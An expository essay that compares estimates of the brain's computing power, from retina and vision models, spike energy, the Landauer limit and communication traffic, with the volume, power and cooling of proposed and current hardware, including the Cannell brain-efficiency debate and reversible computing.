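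The retina may also be unrepresentative of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, so scaling up from it may leave out much of the computation for learning. Signals pass through it mostly in one direction, while the cortex has many loops. It also has to be transparent, because light must pass through several layers of cells to reach the ones that detect it. Moravec argued that because vision matters so much, evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average tissue, in which case his estimate is too high. But several retina researchers whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

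### Doing the retina's job or predicting its spikes

Moravec's programs did only part of what the retina does. The retina can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash did not arrive, adjust to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and suppress vision while the eyes jump. Ten images per second may also be too few. Moravec acknowledged elsewhere that people can notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, and using that rate would multiply his result by five.

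Neural networks that predict the output of individual retinal cells need far more computation, and Carlsmith discusses two of them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict how ganglion cells, the neurons whose axons form the optic nerve, respond to natural images. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' actual responses. The highest possible correlation is about 0.8, because the cells don't respond with perfect consistency.

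The network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict one cell, but nearly all of this goes into early layers that many cells can share. Predicting 2,500 cells takes only 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10⁷ per cell. At that rate, a million ganglion cells would take 10¹³ FLOP/s. If only ten cells could share the early layers, the total would be 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith uses the lower figure but says he has no clear way to choose the number of cells that share these layers.

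Batty and colleagues (2017) used a recurrent network, in which part of each step's output feeds into the next step, and captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. The network takes about 10⁵ FLOP per 0.83-millisecond step, or roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith allows one network per ganglion cell, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina.

| Basis for scaling | Brain divided by retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From Maheswaranathan's 10¹³ | From Batty's 10¹⁴ |
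|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

The two networks need 10,000 and 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec's programs. Some of the gap comes from work that Moravec left out, but Carlsmith doubts that this explains all of it. Moravec estimated the computation needed to find edges and movements, while the networks have to predict each cell's spikes, including any details that vision does not need. Estimates based on the networks are therefore closer to an emulation estimate.

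The networks may also be larger than necessary. Maheswaranathan's network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the responses of 2,500 cells to black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. An efficient image classifier uses about half as much to process ten colour images per second at 224 by 224 pixels. The classifier has to find edges to identify an object, so it does some of the retina's work and much that the retina doesn't do.

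However, neither retinal network fully replaces the tissue. Researchers trained both on a narrow range of images, and Maheswaranathan's used salamander cells. Neither adapts to changing light, though one expert thought adding this would take little extra computation. A complete model might also have to reproduce how the cells fire together. Carlsmith treats the resulting estimates, 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, as weak evidence that the brain needs more computing power than the synaptic counts suggest.

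### Hearing, language and image recognition

Kurzweil scaled up from hearing in 2005. He used software by Lloyd Watts that reproduces parts of the human auditory system, including the ability to work out where a sound is coming from. According to Carlsmith's summary, it needed 10¹¹ calculations per second for a job that occupies about 0.1% of the brain:

10¹¹ ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁴ calculations per second

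The result matches Moravec's, but the 0.1% is hard to check. Drexler made a similar estimate in 2019 from the speech-recognition program Deep Speech 2, which needed 10⁹ FLOP/s. He assumed that speech recognition takes more than 0.1% of the brain, which gives at most 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. Recognising speech does not seem a hundred times simpler than locating a sound, so much of the difference probably comes from how the programs work. Drexler also estimated 10¹³ FLOP/s from a translation program that needed 10¹¹ FLOP/s, assuming that translation occupies 1% of the brain.

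Carlsmith's own version starts with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its first five guesses include the correct category 95% of the time, about as often as a person's do after training on the task. The network uses 10⁹ FLOP per image, so it needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten images per second, which is about as many as people can recognise.

He compares the network with the visual cortex, which he guesses has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. Some evidence suggests that the two work alike. Early layers of such networks respond to lines and edges, as do neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process images. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues used a network trained to classify images to predict the firing of V1 neurons in monkeys. The predictions accounted for about half of the variation in firing that was due to the images.

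But the images explained only a small part of what the neurons did. Cadena and colleagues discarded almost half of the neurons because images explained less than 15% of the variation in their firing, and the average among the rest was about 28%. Multiplying the fractions together implies that the network accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in V1. Other work has found that V1 in mice also responds to the animal's movements and to where it thinks it is in a maze, so the visual cortex evidently does more than classify images.

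Carlsmith therefore needs two more numbers. One is the share of the brain's capacity that goes on image classification while a person is doing it. The other is how much larger the network would have to be to classify images as well as people do, since people recognise far more than 1,000 categories and cope better with unusual views. His low estimate assumes that classification takes 10% of the visual cortex and that the network needs to be 10 times larger. His high estimate assumes 1% of V1 and a network 1,000 times larger:

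low estimate: (10¹⁰ × 10) ÷ (0.001 to 0.01) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

high estimate: (10¹⁰ × 1,000) ÷ (0.00003 to 0.0003) = 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A middle estimate, with 1% of the visual cortex and a network 100 times larger, gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith says he made these numbers up. A factor of 10 would cover the difference between the network's 150,000 input values and the optic nerve's million fibres. A factor of 100 corresponds to BiT-L, a network that did better on photographs unlike those in its training data. The last factor of 10 is a guess. Starting with a different task can change the estimate even more. EfficientDet-D7, which also marks where each object is in the image, takes 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2.

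Carlsmith also doubts that the share of the visual cortex the network replaces has a definite value. He compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. A wheelbarrow does some of a horse's work, but that doesn't mean it replaces even a millionth of a leg. The problem is less serious if the brain and the network solve the task in similar ways, so the evidence from V1 matters. He treats his result as weak evidence that 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of his synaptic range, is not much too low.

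### How many spikes the brain can afford

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how much it can do per second. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed estimating the brain's computing power from this wattage and the energy a nerve signal uses.

Later figures for the cost of a spike make a calculation of this type simple. Lennie estimated in 2003 that one spike in the cortex uses 2.4 × 10⁹ molecules of ATP, the chemical that supplies energy to cells. Each molecule releases about 25 kT, where kT is the unit of thermal energy in the Landauer formula, or 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. One spike therefore uses about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. If the brain spent all its energy on spikes, it could produce

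20 ÷ (2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁰ spikes per second

This is about one spike per second for each of 86 billion neurons. If each spike reaches 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, the brain has at most 8 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. The more energy the brain needs for other things, such as maintaining the voltage of resting neurons, the lower the true maximum is. It could be higher if spikes in the small cells of the cerebellum, which make up most of the brain's neurons, use less energy than spikes in the cortex.

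The calculation puts a limit on the number of synaptic events but not on the computation in each one. Converting events to FLOP/s still requires choosing a number of FLOPs per event, which these methods were supposed to avoid. The calculation also overlaps with the evidence behind Carlsmith's count, because his mean firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz relies heavily on Lennie's figures.

### The Landauer ceiling

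A limit from physics avoids any assumption about spikes. At body temperature, erasing one bit releases at least 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that uses 20 watts can erase at most

20 ÷ (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Rough estimates suggest that about 40% of the brain's energy goes to maintenance such as making proteins, and excluding that energy lowers the upper limit to about 4 × 10²¹.

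If the brain worked like a digital computer, the ceiling would convert directly into a limit in FLOP/s. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. A machine with the brain's power and temperature could therefore perform at most about 9 × 10²⁰ such operations per second. Real circuits also erase bits at intermediate steps. In a 2011 comparison by Hänninen and colleagues, the most efficient digital multiplier erased 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹ per second.

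But the brain doesn't have to work this way, and the number of bits a process erases is weak evidence of how many FLOP it takes to reproduce. If a machine adds 7 and 5 and keeps only the 12, it erases information, because many other pairs also add up to 12. If it also keeps the 5, it can recover the 7, so it erases nothing. Programmers can rewrite any computation to preserve information in this way. As Carlsmith understands it, this takes only modest extra time and memory, though the point is still somewhat controversial. In principle, a machine could therefore do a huge amount of computation while erasing very few bits.

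The ceiling doesn't limit how much computing power an emulation might need. A sealed glass of water at a steady temperature uses no energy, yet simulating all its molecules would take an astronomical number of FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for models that include the brain's chemistry, 10²⁵ FLOP/s and above, are also far higher than the ceiling of 7 × 10²¹. Exceeding it doesn't make them wrong, because such models calculate many physical details that the brain may not use to process information.

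The ceiling limits the FLOP/s needed for task-matching only if two further assumptions hold. Useful operations in the brain must erase at least one bit each on average, and one FLOP must be enough to do the work of one such operation.

The physicists Jess Riedel and Jared Kaplan told Carlsmith they expected something like this to be true. Riedel pointed out that the brain has to discard most of what the senses take in. Trillions of photons reach the eye, but a person may only need to learn from them whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or the right. Kaplan said that computing systems rarely do much with a bit before they erase it. Christiano was less sure about erasure, arguing that if evolution had found a way to compute without erasing information, brains might have relied on it from the start.

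The brain's physical parts are stronger evidence. Computing without erasure saves energy only if the hardware wastes almost none, which would take extremely precise engineering. The brain is warm, its parts are large, and it relies on chemical diffusion, which always wastes energy. A spike uses about 6 × 10¹⁰ kT to send what may be a single bit, while the Landauer limit is about 0.7 kT. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, said that researchers don't know enough to rule out that some processes in the brain come close to the limit.

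Christiano was confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the work of one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second, so this would limit it to the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is a hundredth of the estimate from scaling Beniaguev's deep network up to 10¹¹ neurons. If Christiano is right, most of that network's computation contributes nothing to the brain's abilities. But his limit comes from a judgement about how much useful work an ATP molecule can do, not from the Landauer formula.

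Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain's tasks takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He bases this mainly on the experts' confidence, the physical arguments and the lower estimates from other methods. He does not consider this figure a strict physical limit on FLOP/s.

### Counting signals instead of calculations

Computers spend much of their time and energy moving data, and the brain probably does too. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, first published in 2015, estimates that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy for communication, and the axons that carry signals make up much of its mass. Spikes carry most long-distance signals, so counting them is easier than working out what the brain calculates.

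AI Impacts expresses this traffic in TEPS, the number of links that a supercomputer follows each second when it searches a random network. It treats neurons as the network's points and synapses as its links, and counts one traversal whenever a spike reaches a synapse:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10¹⁴ synapses × (0.1 to 2) spikes per second = 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

AI Impacts suggests treating this estimate as the minimum communication needed to simulate the brain's connections and firing. The estimate leaves out signals within neurons and assumes that following one link in the computer test carries about as much information as one spike.

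The largest test networks are broadly comparable to a brain. They have about 2 × 10¹² points with an average of 32 links each, or roughly 3.5 × 10¹³ links in all. The brain has fewer points but five to nine times as many links. AI Impacts expects the extra links to make each one only slightly harder to follow. The brain may be easier to handle than a random network if most of its connections are local. In November 2014, the fastest computer on the test, Sequoia, reached 2.4 × 10¹³ TEPS, near the bottom of the range estimated for the brain.

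AI Impacts converted its TEPS estimate to FLOP/s using the ratio it had found in eight supercomputers, about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. At 500, the brain's range becomes about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But a brain's TEPS are the same as its synaptic events per second, so this conversion assumes 500 FLOP per synaptic event, which is five times the top of Carlsmith's range and isn't based on any evidence about synapses.

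Christiano used a different measure of traffic and got a lower result. He allowed about 10 bits per spike, so 10¹¹ neurons firing once a second would send around 10¹¹ bytes per second to nearby cells. He estimated long-distance traffic at 10⁹ bytes per second. Nvidia's V100, the graphics processor in Carlsmith's comparison, moves 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to and from other chips. If the brain balances communication and computation as the V100 does, it should perform no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

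Comparing memory instead gives a very different answer. The V100 holds 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes, so storing the strengths of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses at one byte each would take about 3,000 to 30,000 chips. Together, these chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

In 1998, Moravec used memory capacity to support his estimate from the retina. He wrote that computers had long had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, so a brain with 10¹⁴ bytes should need about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. That ratio has not stayed constant, since the V100 performs more than 3,000 FLOP/s for each byte of memory. Brains and chips also face different constraints, and the best balance between memory, communication and arithmetic varies by task. Carlsmith did not examine these comparisons closely and gives them little weight.

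### How far the agreement is independent

| Method | Inputs | Result | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina programs | 10⁹ instructions per second, scaled by volume or mass | 10¹⁴ instructions per second | The programs do only part of the retina's work |
| Networks that predict retinal cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, scaled by 10³ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s | The networks may be much larger than necessary |
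| Kurzweil's hearing estimate | 10¹¹ calculations per second for 0.1% of the brain | 10¹⁴ calculations per second | The share of the brain |
| Carlsmith's image recognition estimate | 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a network 10 to 1,000 times larger, 0.003 to 1% of the brain | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Guesses for both the share and the network's size |
| Energy per spike | 20 watts, 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike, 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron | At most 8 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second | No figure for the operations in each event |
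| Landauer ceiling | 20 watts, 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit | At most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second | The conversion from erasures to FLOP/s |
| AI Impacts' traffic estimate | Synapses, firing rate, 500 FLOP/s per TEPS | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | A ratio taken from supercomputers |

Several of these results overlap with Carlsmith's synaptic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but they are not all separate evidence for it. The traffic estimate uses the same inputs as the synaptic count, the number of synapses and their firing rate. Carlsmith had already used the energy per spike to help show that this rate is low. Neither adds information about how much computation a synaptic event needs, the source of most of the disagreement. The Landauer ceiling is independent of the synaptic count, but it is so high that even the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s from Beniaguev's network falls below it.

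The estimates from vision and hearing are the most independent evidence, because they start with the computation that a working program needs. Their agreement with the synaptic count could still be partly luck, since the choice of multiplier alone can change the retina's result a thousandfold. Estimates based on programs that do a similar job to the tissue mostly fall between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which weakly supports Carlsmith's range as a task-matching estimate. Estimates based on networks that predict the retina's spikes are 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or more, so the agreement does not extend to emulation.

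## Hardware the size of a brain: volume, power and heat

If the whole brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, each cubic centimetre performs about 7 × 10¹¹, using 0.015 watts. Drexler and Kurzweil both expected future hardware to do far more in the same space. Their volumes are plausible given the technology they assumed, but power and heat are much harder to deal with.

### Drexler's cubic centimetre

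Drexler's notes to *Engines of Creation* explain how he fits the brain's circuitry into less than a cubic centimetre. He allows one tiny mechanical computer for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, the top of the usual range, and gives each computer a volume of 0.0003 cubic micrometres:

10¹⁵ × 0.0003 µm³ = 3 × 10¹¹ µm³ = 0.3 cm³

Memory takes another 0.3 cubic centimetres and wires about 0.01, for a total of 0.61.

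A cube with a volume of 0.0003 cubic micrometres is 67 nanometres wide, while a synapse is 200 to 500 nanometres across. If the cube were as dense as diamond, it would contain about 50 million atoms, enough for a simple machine if every atom is in the right place. Ordinary chips pack their parts far less tightly. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 208 billion transistors on roughly 16 square centimetres of silicon, so each transistor and its share of the wiring occupy a square 88 nanometres wide, which is large enough to hold Drexler's whole computer.

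The allowance for wires looks too small. It is 0.01 cubic centimetres, or 10⁸ cubic nanometres for each of 10¹¹ neurons. If a neuron needs a centimetre of wire, counting all the branches, the wire can be about 3 nanometres thick. A centimetre of copper that thin has a resistance of at least 17 million ohms, so it charges slowly, and a signal would take about 17 microseconds to reach the far end, compared with less than a tenth of a nanosecond at half the speed of light. Chip designers avoid such delays by making long wires thicker and placing amplifiers along them, which takes more space and energy. But even with a hundred times as much wire, Drexler's machine would be only 1.6 cubic centimetres, about a thousandth of the brain's volume.

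### Cooling a brain that runs a million times faster

Drexler also gives the example of a mug-sized block that uses 15 megawatts and needs three tonnes of cooling water a minute. A 15-watt brain would use this much power if it ran a million times faster, as his speed ratios suggest, with the same energy per operation.

The water figure is consistent with the power. Three tonnes a minute is 50 kilograms per second, and heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,200 joules:

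15,000,000 ÷ (50 × 4,200) ≈ 71 °C

Water that enters at 20 °C would therefore leave at about 91 °C, just below boiling.

Getting that much water through a mug is harder. If the mug is 8 centimetres across and half its cross-section is open, the water has to move at 20 metres per second. The heat also has to reach the water, and the 300-cubic-centimetre block produces 50 kilowatts per cubic centimetre. In 1981, David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease, in *High-Performance Heat Sinking for VLSI*, removed 790 watts per square centimetre from silicon by running water through very narrow channels cut into it. At that rate, the mug needs 1.9 square metres of cooled surface, or one cooled layer every 0.16 millimetres. Pumping water through such narrow gaps at 20 metres per second could take tens of atmospheres of pressure. None of this breaks a physical law, but the cooling system would be much larger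 than the mug.

The circuitry could not be packed into one cubic centimetre at this power, because cooling water would have to flow through it at more than 500 metres per second. The machine's size therefore depends more on its cooling than on its components.

Electricity would cost little for the work done. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 15-megawatt machine would cost $1,500 an hour. If the machine did a million hours of human-speed thinking in that hour, the electricity for each hour of thinking would cost 0.15 cents.

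### Kurzweil's cube of nanotubes

Carbon nanotubes are cylinders of carbon atoms that can be as little as a nanometre wide and can work as transistors. In a 1999 interview, *Man and Machine Become One*, Kurzweil said that a one-inch cube of nanotube circuits would have about a billion times the brain's computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he gave a figure of up to a hundred million times.

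Only the later figure comes with a derivation. Kurzweil allows a cube 10 nanometres wide for each transistor and its connections, so a cubic inch holds 1.6 × 10¹⁹ transistors. He assumes that a simple computer needs 10⁷ of them, which gives about 10¹² computers. Each performs 10¹² calculations per second:

10¹² computers × 10¹² calculations per second = 10²⁴ calculations per second

That is enough for a hundred million brains by his estimate of 10¹⁶ for reproducing what the brain does, but only 100,000 by his estimate of 10¹⁹ for simulating a particular person's neurons in detail.

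The tenfold drop between Kurzweil's two claims probably reflects a more cautious view of the hardware, rather than a different estimate of the brain. In 1999 he put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so a cube performing 10²⁴ would equal 50 million brains, not a billion. If he used that estimate in the interview, he must have expected the cube to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations per second, 20 times his later figure.

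His later figure still assumes an optimistic speed, with every computer finishing a calculation in a trillionth of a second. The researcher Peter Burke gave that as the theoretical limit for a single nanotube transistor, and his group had demonstrated circuits running at 2.5 GHz. At 2.5 GHz, the cube would perform 2.5 × 10²¹ calculations per second, enough for 250,000 brains at Kurzweil's lower estimate and 250 at his higher one.

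The cube would also have too little memory to store a different mind for each of the hundred million brains whose arithmetic it could do. Kurzweil estimates that a person's working knowledge takes 10¹³ bits and that a record of every connection takes 10¹⁸. If every transistor in the cube stored one bit and none did any computing, the cube would hold the knowledge of 1.6 million people, or the connections of 16.

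His derivation includes no figure for power. Suppose each transistor erases one bit per cycle at the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasure can take:

1.6 × 10¹⁹ transistors × 10¹² cycles per second × 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁰ watts

That is 48 gigawatts, about as much as 48 large nuclear reactors produce, in a cubic inch. If only 1% of the transistors switch in each cycle, the cube still uses 480 megawatts. At the heat density of Drexler's mug, the cube could use 820 kilowatts. At the Landauer limit, this would power about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second if every transistor switched each cycle, or 3 × 10²¹ if 1% did. The cube would match between 3,000 and 300,000 brains at Kurzweil's lower estimate. Real transistors use far more energy than the Landauer limit, so a real cube would do far fewer calculations.

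Kurzweil recognises the problem. He notes that a processor's power use rises with the square of its voltage and that slower processors can run at lower voltages, so many slow processors use less energy than a few fast ones. He adds that this won't be enough in the long run, and he relies on reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, for the remaining energy savings.

### The energy in one synaptic event

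The same kind of calculation can test any claim that hardware could do a million times more than the brain at the same power. At 20 watts and 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, the brain uses

20 ÷ 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per event

This counts all the brain's energy, including what it spends on maintenance. If hardware handled a million times as many events per second on 20 watts, it would have 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for each event, enough to erase about seven bits at the Landauer limit.

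Ordinary arithmetic needs more than seven erasures per operation. An 8-bit addition erases at least eight bits, which limits the gain to about 830,000. The best figure in Hänninen's comparison is 512 bits per multiplication, which would limit the gain to about 13,000.

Assuming 10¹⁵ events per second makes the brain look as efficient as the usual estimates allow. At 10¹⁴ events per second, each event takes 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, and a millionfold gain leaves enough energy for 67 erasures. At 10¹³, it leaves enough for 670, so conventional logic could barely achieve a millionfold gain if it worked at the physical limit and did one multiplication per event.

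Cooling the hardware would not reduce the minimum total energy it needs. The Landauer limit falls in proportion to temperature, but a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even an ideal one uses as much energy as the lower limit saves.

A detailed emulation leaves much less room for improvement. A model with 10,000 compartments per neuron needs about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, so 20 watts would supply 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, enough to erase fewer than six bits at the Landauer limit. A conventional digital computer could not run this emulation in real time on the brain's power, however well it was built.

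At least one artificial system has come fairly close to the limit. Kurzweil describes a 2003 experiment by Ehud Shapiro's group at the Weizmann Institute, in which DNA molecules performed simple computations in a liquid. Two spoonfuls held 3 × 10¹⁶ molecular computers, which together performed 6.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 50 millionths of a watt. That is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, about 25 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But each molecule took about 45 seconds per operation, which is much slower than a neuron. All the molecules had to perform the same operation at once, and nobody could have programmed the liquid to behave like a brain.

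### Chips in 2026

The best chips now use about as much energy per arithmetic operation as the brain does per synaptic event. Nvidia rates Blackwell Ultra at 15 petaFLOP/s (1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) with 4-bit numbers and at up to 1,400 watts, which is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. Its 2026 successor, Rubin, is rated at up to 50 petaFLOP/s, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation if it uses about 2 kilowatts.

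| Event or operation | Energy in joules | Bit erasures at the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| One spike in the cortex | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
| H100, 16-bit operation | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Synaptic event, at 10¹⁴ per second | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 × 10⁷ |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit operation | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Rubin, 4-bit operation, assuming 2 kilowatts | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁷ |
| Synaptic event, at 10¹⁵ per second | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 × 10⁶ |
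| DNA computer, one step | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 25 |
| Synaptic event with a millionfold gain | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 7 |

This comparison favors the chips. Their ratings are peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach, and count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, which may be enough for a synapse's strength but probably not for a neuron's voltage. If a synaptic event is equivalent to 100 FLOP, Carlsmith's upper figure, the brain is a hundred times more efficient than a count of one FLOP per event implies.

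If the brain's total computation is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, chips already perform far more computation per unit of volume. Blackwell Ultra's silicon, if it is 0.8 millimetres thick, has a volume of about 1.3 cubic centimetres and performs 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second per cubic centimetre, 16,000 times as many as brain tissue. It also produces about 1,100 watts of heat per cubic centimetre, more than 70,000 times as much as the same volume of brain. If the brain's total is instead 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, the amount needed to model neurons with 10,000 compartments, brain tissue performs nearly 80 times as much computation per cubic centimetre as the chip.

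A complete machine is much bulkier than its silicon. The chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes about 350 chips, which together use about 490 kilowatts. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, and five racks fill a small room. Most of that space goes to memory, power supplies, cooling and the connections between chips, while the arithmetic units would fit inside a skull.

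Drexler's mug produces about 45 times as much heat per cubic centimetre as Blackwell Ultra's silicon. The chip sheds its heat through one large flat face, at about 90 watts per square centimetre. If hundreds of these chips were stacked into a solid block, the inner ones couldn't cool down unless water ran between the layers.

### Communication takes more energy than computation

Sending signals accounts for the largest share of the energy used by the brain, as it does in computers. William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) divided up the energy budget of the human cortex in *Communication Consumes 35 Times More Energy Than Computation in the Human Cortex*. Computation here means the work a neuron does as it combines its inputs, and communication means carrying spikes along axons and releasing neurotransmitter.

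Levy and Calvert found that computation in the cortex uses only about 0.1 watts, while communication uses 3.5 watts. Both figures are for energy supplied by ATP and exclude the energy lost in making ATP from glucose, which is one reason they are so far below the 20 watts usually given for the brain. They also calculated that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the theoretical minimum energy for the same work.

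Better arithmetic circuits would therefore save little energy by themselves. If the cortex's computation took no energy and its communication took as much as before, the saving would be less than 3%. Shrinking the whole machine would save more, because signals would travel shorter distances.

Chips have the same problem. A typical wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, so charging one millimetre to 0.7 volts takes 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, that is more than its total energy use divided by the number of events, and a millimetre is less than a hundredth of the brain's length. The energy falls with the square of the voltage, so charging the wire to 0.07 volts would take a hundredth as much, but weaker signals are harder to tell from noise.

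### Is the brain close to the practical limit?

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Dividing the energy of a synaptic event by the Landauer limit gives a similar factor, about 7 million.

Cannell disputes this in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He treats the energy, space, speed and learning efficiency of a thinking machine as separate quantities. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a later post about the debate, summarises him as claiming that the brain is on the Pareto frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth. On this view, no design could improve one of these without worsening another. A chip that is faster than the brain but uses more energy per operation would not disprove the claim.

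Cannell has three main reasons for thinking the Landauer limit is the wrong comparison. A useful bit has to be reliable, which he says takes about 50 times the minimum energy. A synapse multiplies a signal by a weight and adds the result to a total, using continuously varying quantities, which is more than flipping a switch. Most of the energy in any large computer is spent moving signals between its parts.

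The factor of 50 comes from thermal noise. An energy barrier of height E keeps a stored bit in place, and random motion carries it over the barrier with a probability of roughly

e^(−E/kT)

An error rate of one in 10¹⁵ requires an energy barrier of about 35 kT, which is 50 times kT ln 2. At 35 kT per bit, a multiplier that erases 512 bits would need at least 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per multiplication. The brain's 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per event would be about 260 times this limit, which excludes the energy for wires. The wires could plausibly use most of the remaining energy.

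*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that Cannell's analysis of thermodynamic efficiency is flawed. The disagreement over reliability is about whether the barrier's energy must be lost as heat. Ordinary circuits turn it into heat every time they switch. A circuit that raised and lowered the barrier slowly could in principle recover nearly all of it, and a reliable erasure would then take little more than kT ln 2. Cannell cites Landauer and several later physicists to support his higher figure, but that figure describes ordinary fast switches better than it describes erasure in general.

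Charging and discharging a metal wire wastes energy in proportion to its length, but no physical law requires a fixed loss for every millimetre a bit travels. Brains have no superconductors or optical fibres. Light in a fibre can carry a signal for kilometres with little loss, although producing and detecting the light takes energy.

It is also unclear why a synapse needs to move so many molecules. Each event involves thousands of neurotransmitter molecules and ions, which the cell then has to pump back or recycle. Some of this redundancy makes the signal more precise, but nobody has shown that the brain uses the smallest number that would work. The brain also had to be made of living cells, run on food an animal could find, and stay at a safe temperature. A machine powered by a power station and cooled by a river doesn't face those constraints, so a brain that is efficient under them may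 be inefficient by the machine's standards.

Few people were able to judge the physics. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* sought an in-depth review of his technical claims, and its author admitted being unable to assess them. The thermodynamic argument against Cannell seems sound, so the brain is probably many powers of ten from the ultimate limit. His argument is more persuasive about conventional electronics, which may improve by only a few powers of ten.

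Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that if the brain is near the practical limit of efficiency, building hardware that matches it will use up most of the possible improvements and leave little room for a sudden leap in AI afterwards. A commenter on the essay doubts this because better algorithms could let AI match the brain's abilities before its hardware matches the brain's efficiency. Efficiency also matters less to a machine's owner than to an animal. A computer that used 10,000 times the brain's power would draw 200 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $20 an hour, roughly what many people earn.

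### Reversible computing

A computer that never erased information would avoid the Landauer limit, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can work this way. The computer keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer and then runs the program backwards to restore the starting state.

Copying the answer out still takes energy, but usually very little compared with the computation. Errors are more serious, because correcting one means erasing the wrong bit. In Kurzweil's example, one error in every 10¹⁰ operations limits the saving to a factor of 10¹⁰.

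That limit undermines Kurzweil's most ambitious claim, that a kilogram of matter could perform 10⁴² calculations per second without much heat. He bases this estimate on 10²⁷ bits that could each change 10¹⁵ times a second. With his own error rate, the machine would have to correct 10³² errors per second. Correcting them at the Landauer limit would release 300 gigawatts of heat.

Reversible circuits also have to run slowly. Charging a wire gradually wastes less energy than charging it suddenly, and the loss per operation is roughly proportional to the speed. A circuit running ten times slower loses a tenth as much energy per operation and a hundredth as much power. A million circuits, each running a thousand times slower, therefore do a thousand times as much work as one full-speed circuit for the same power.

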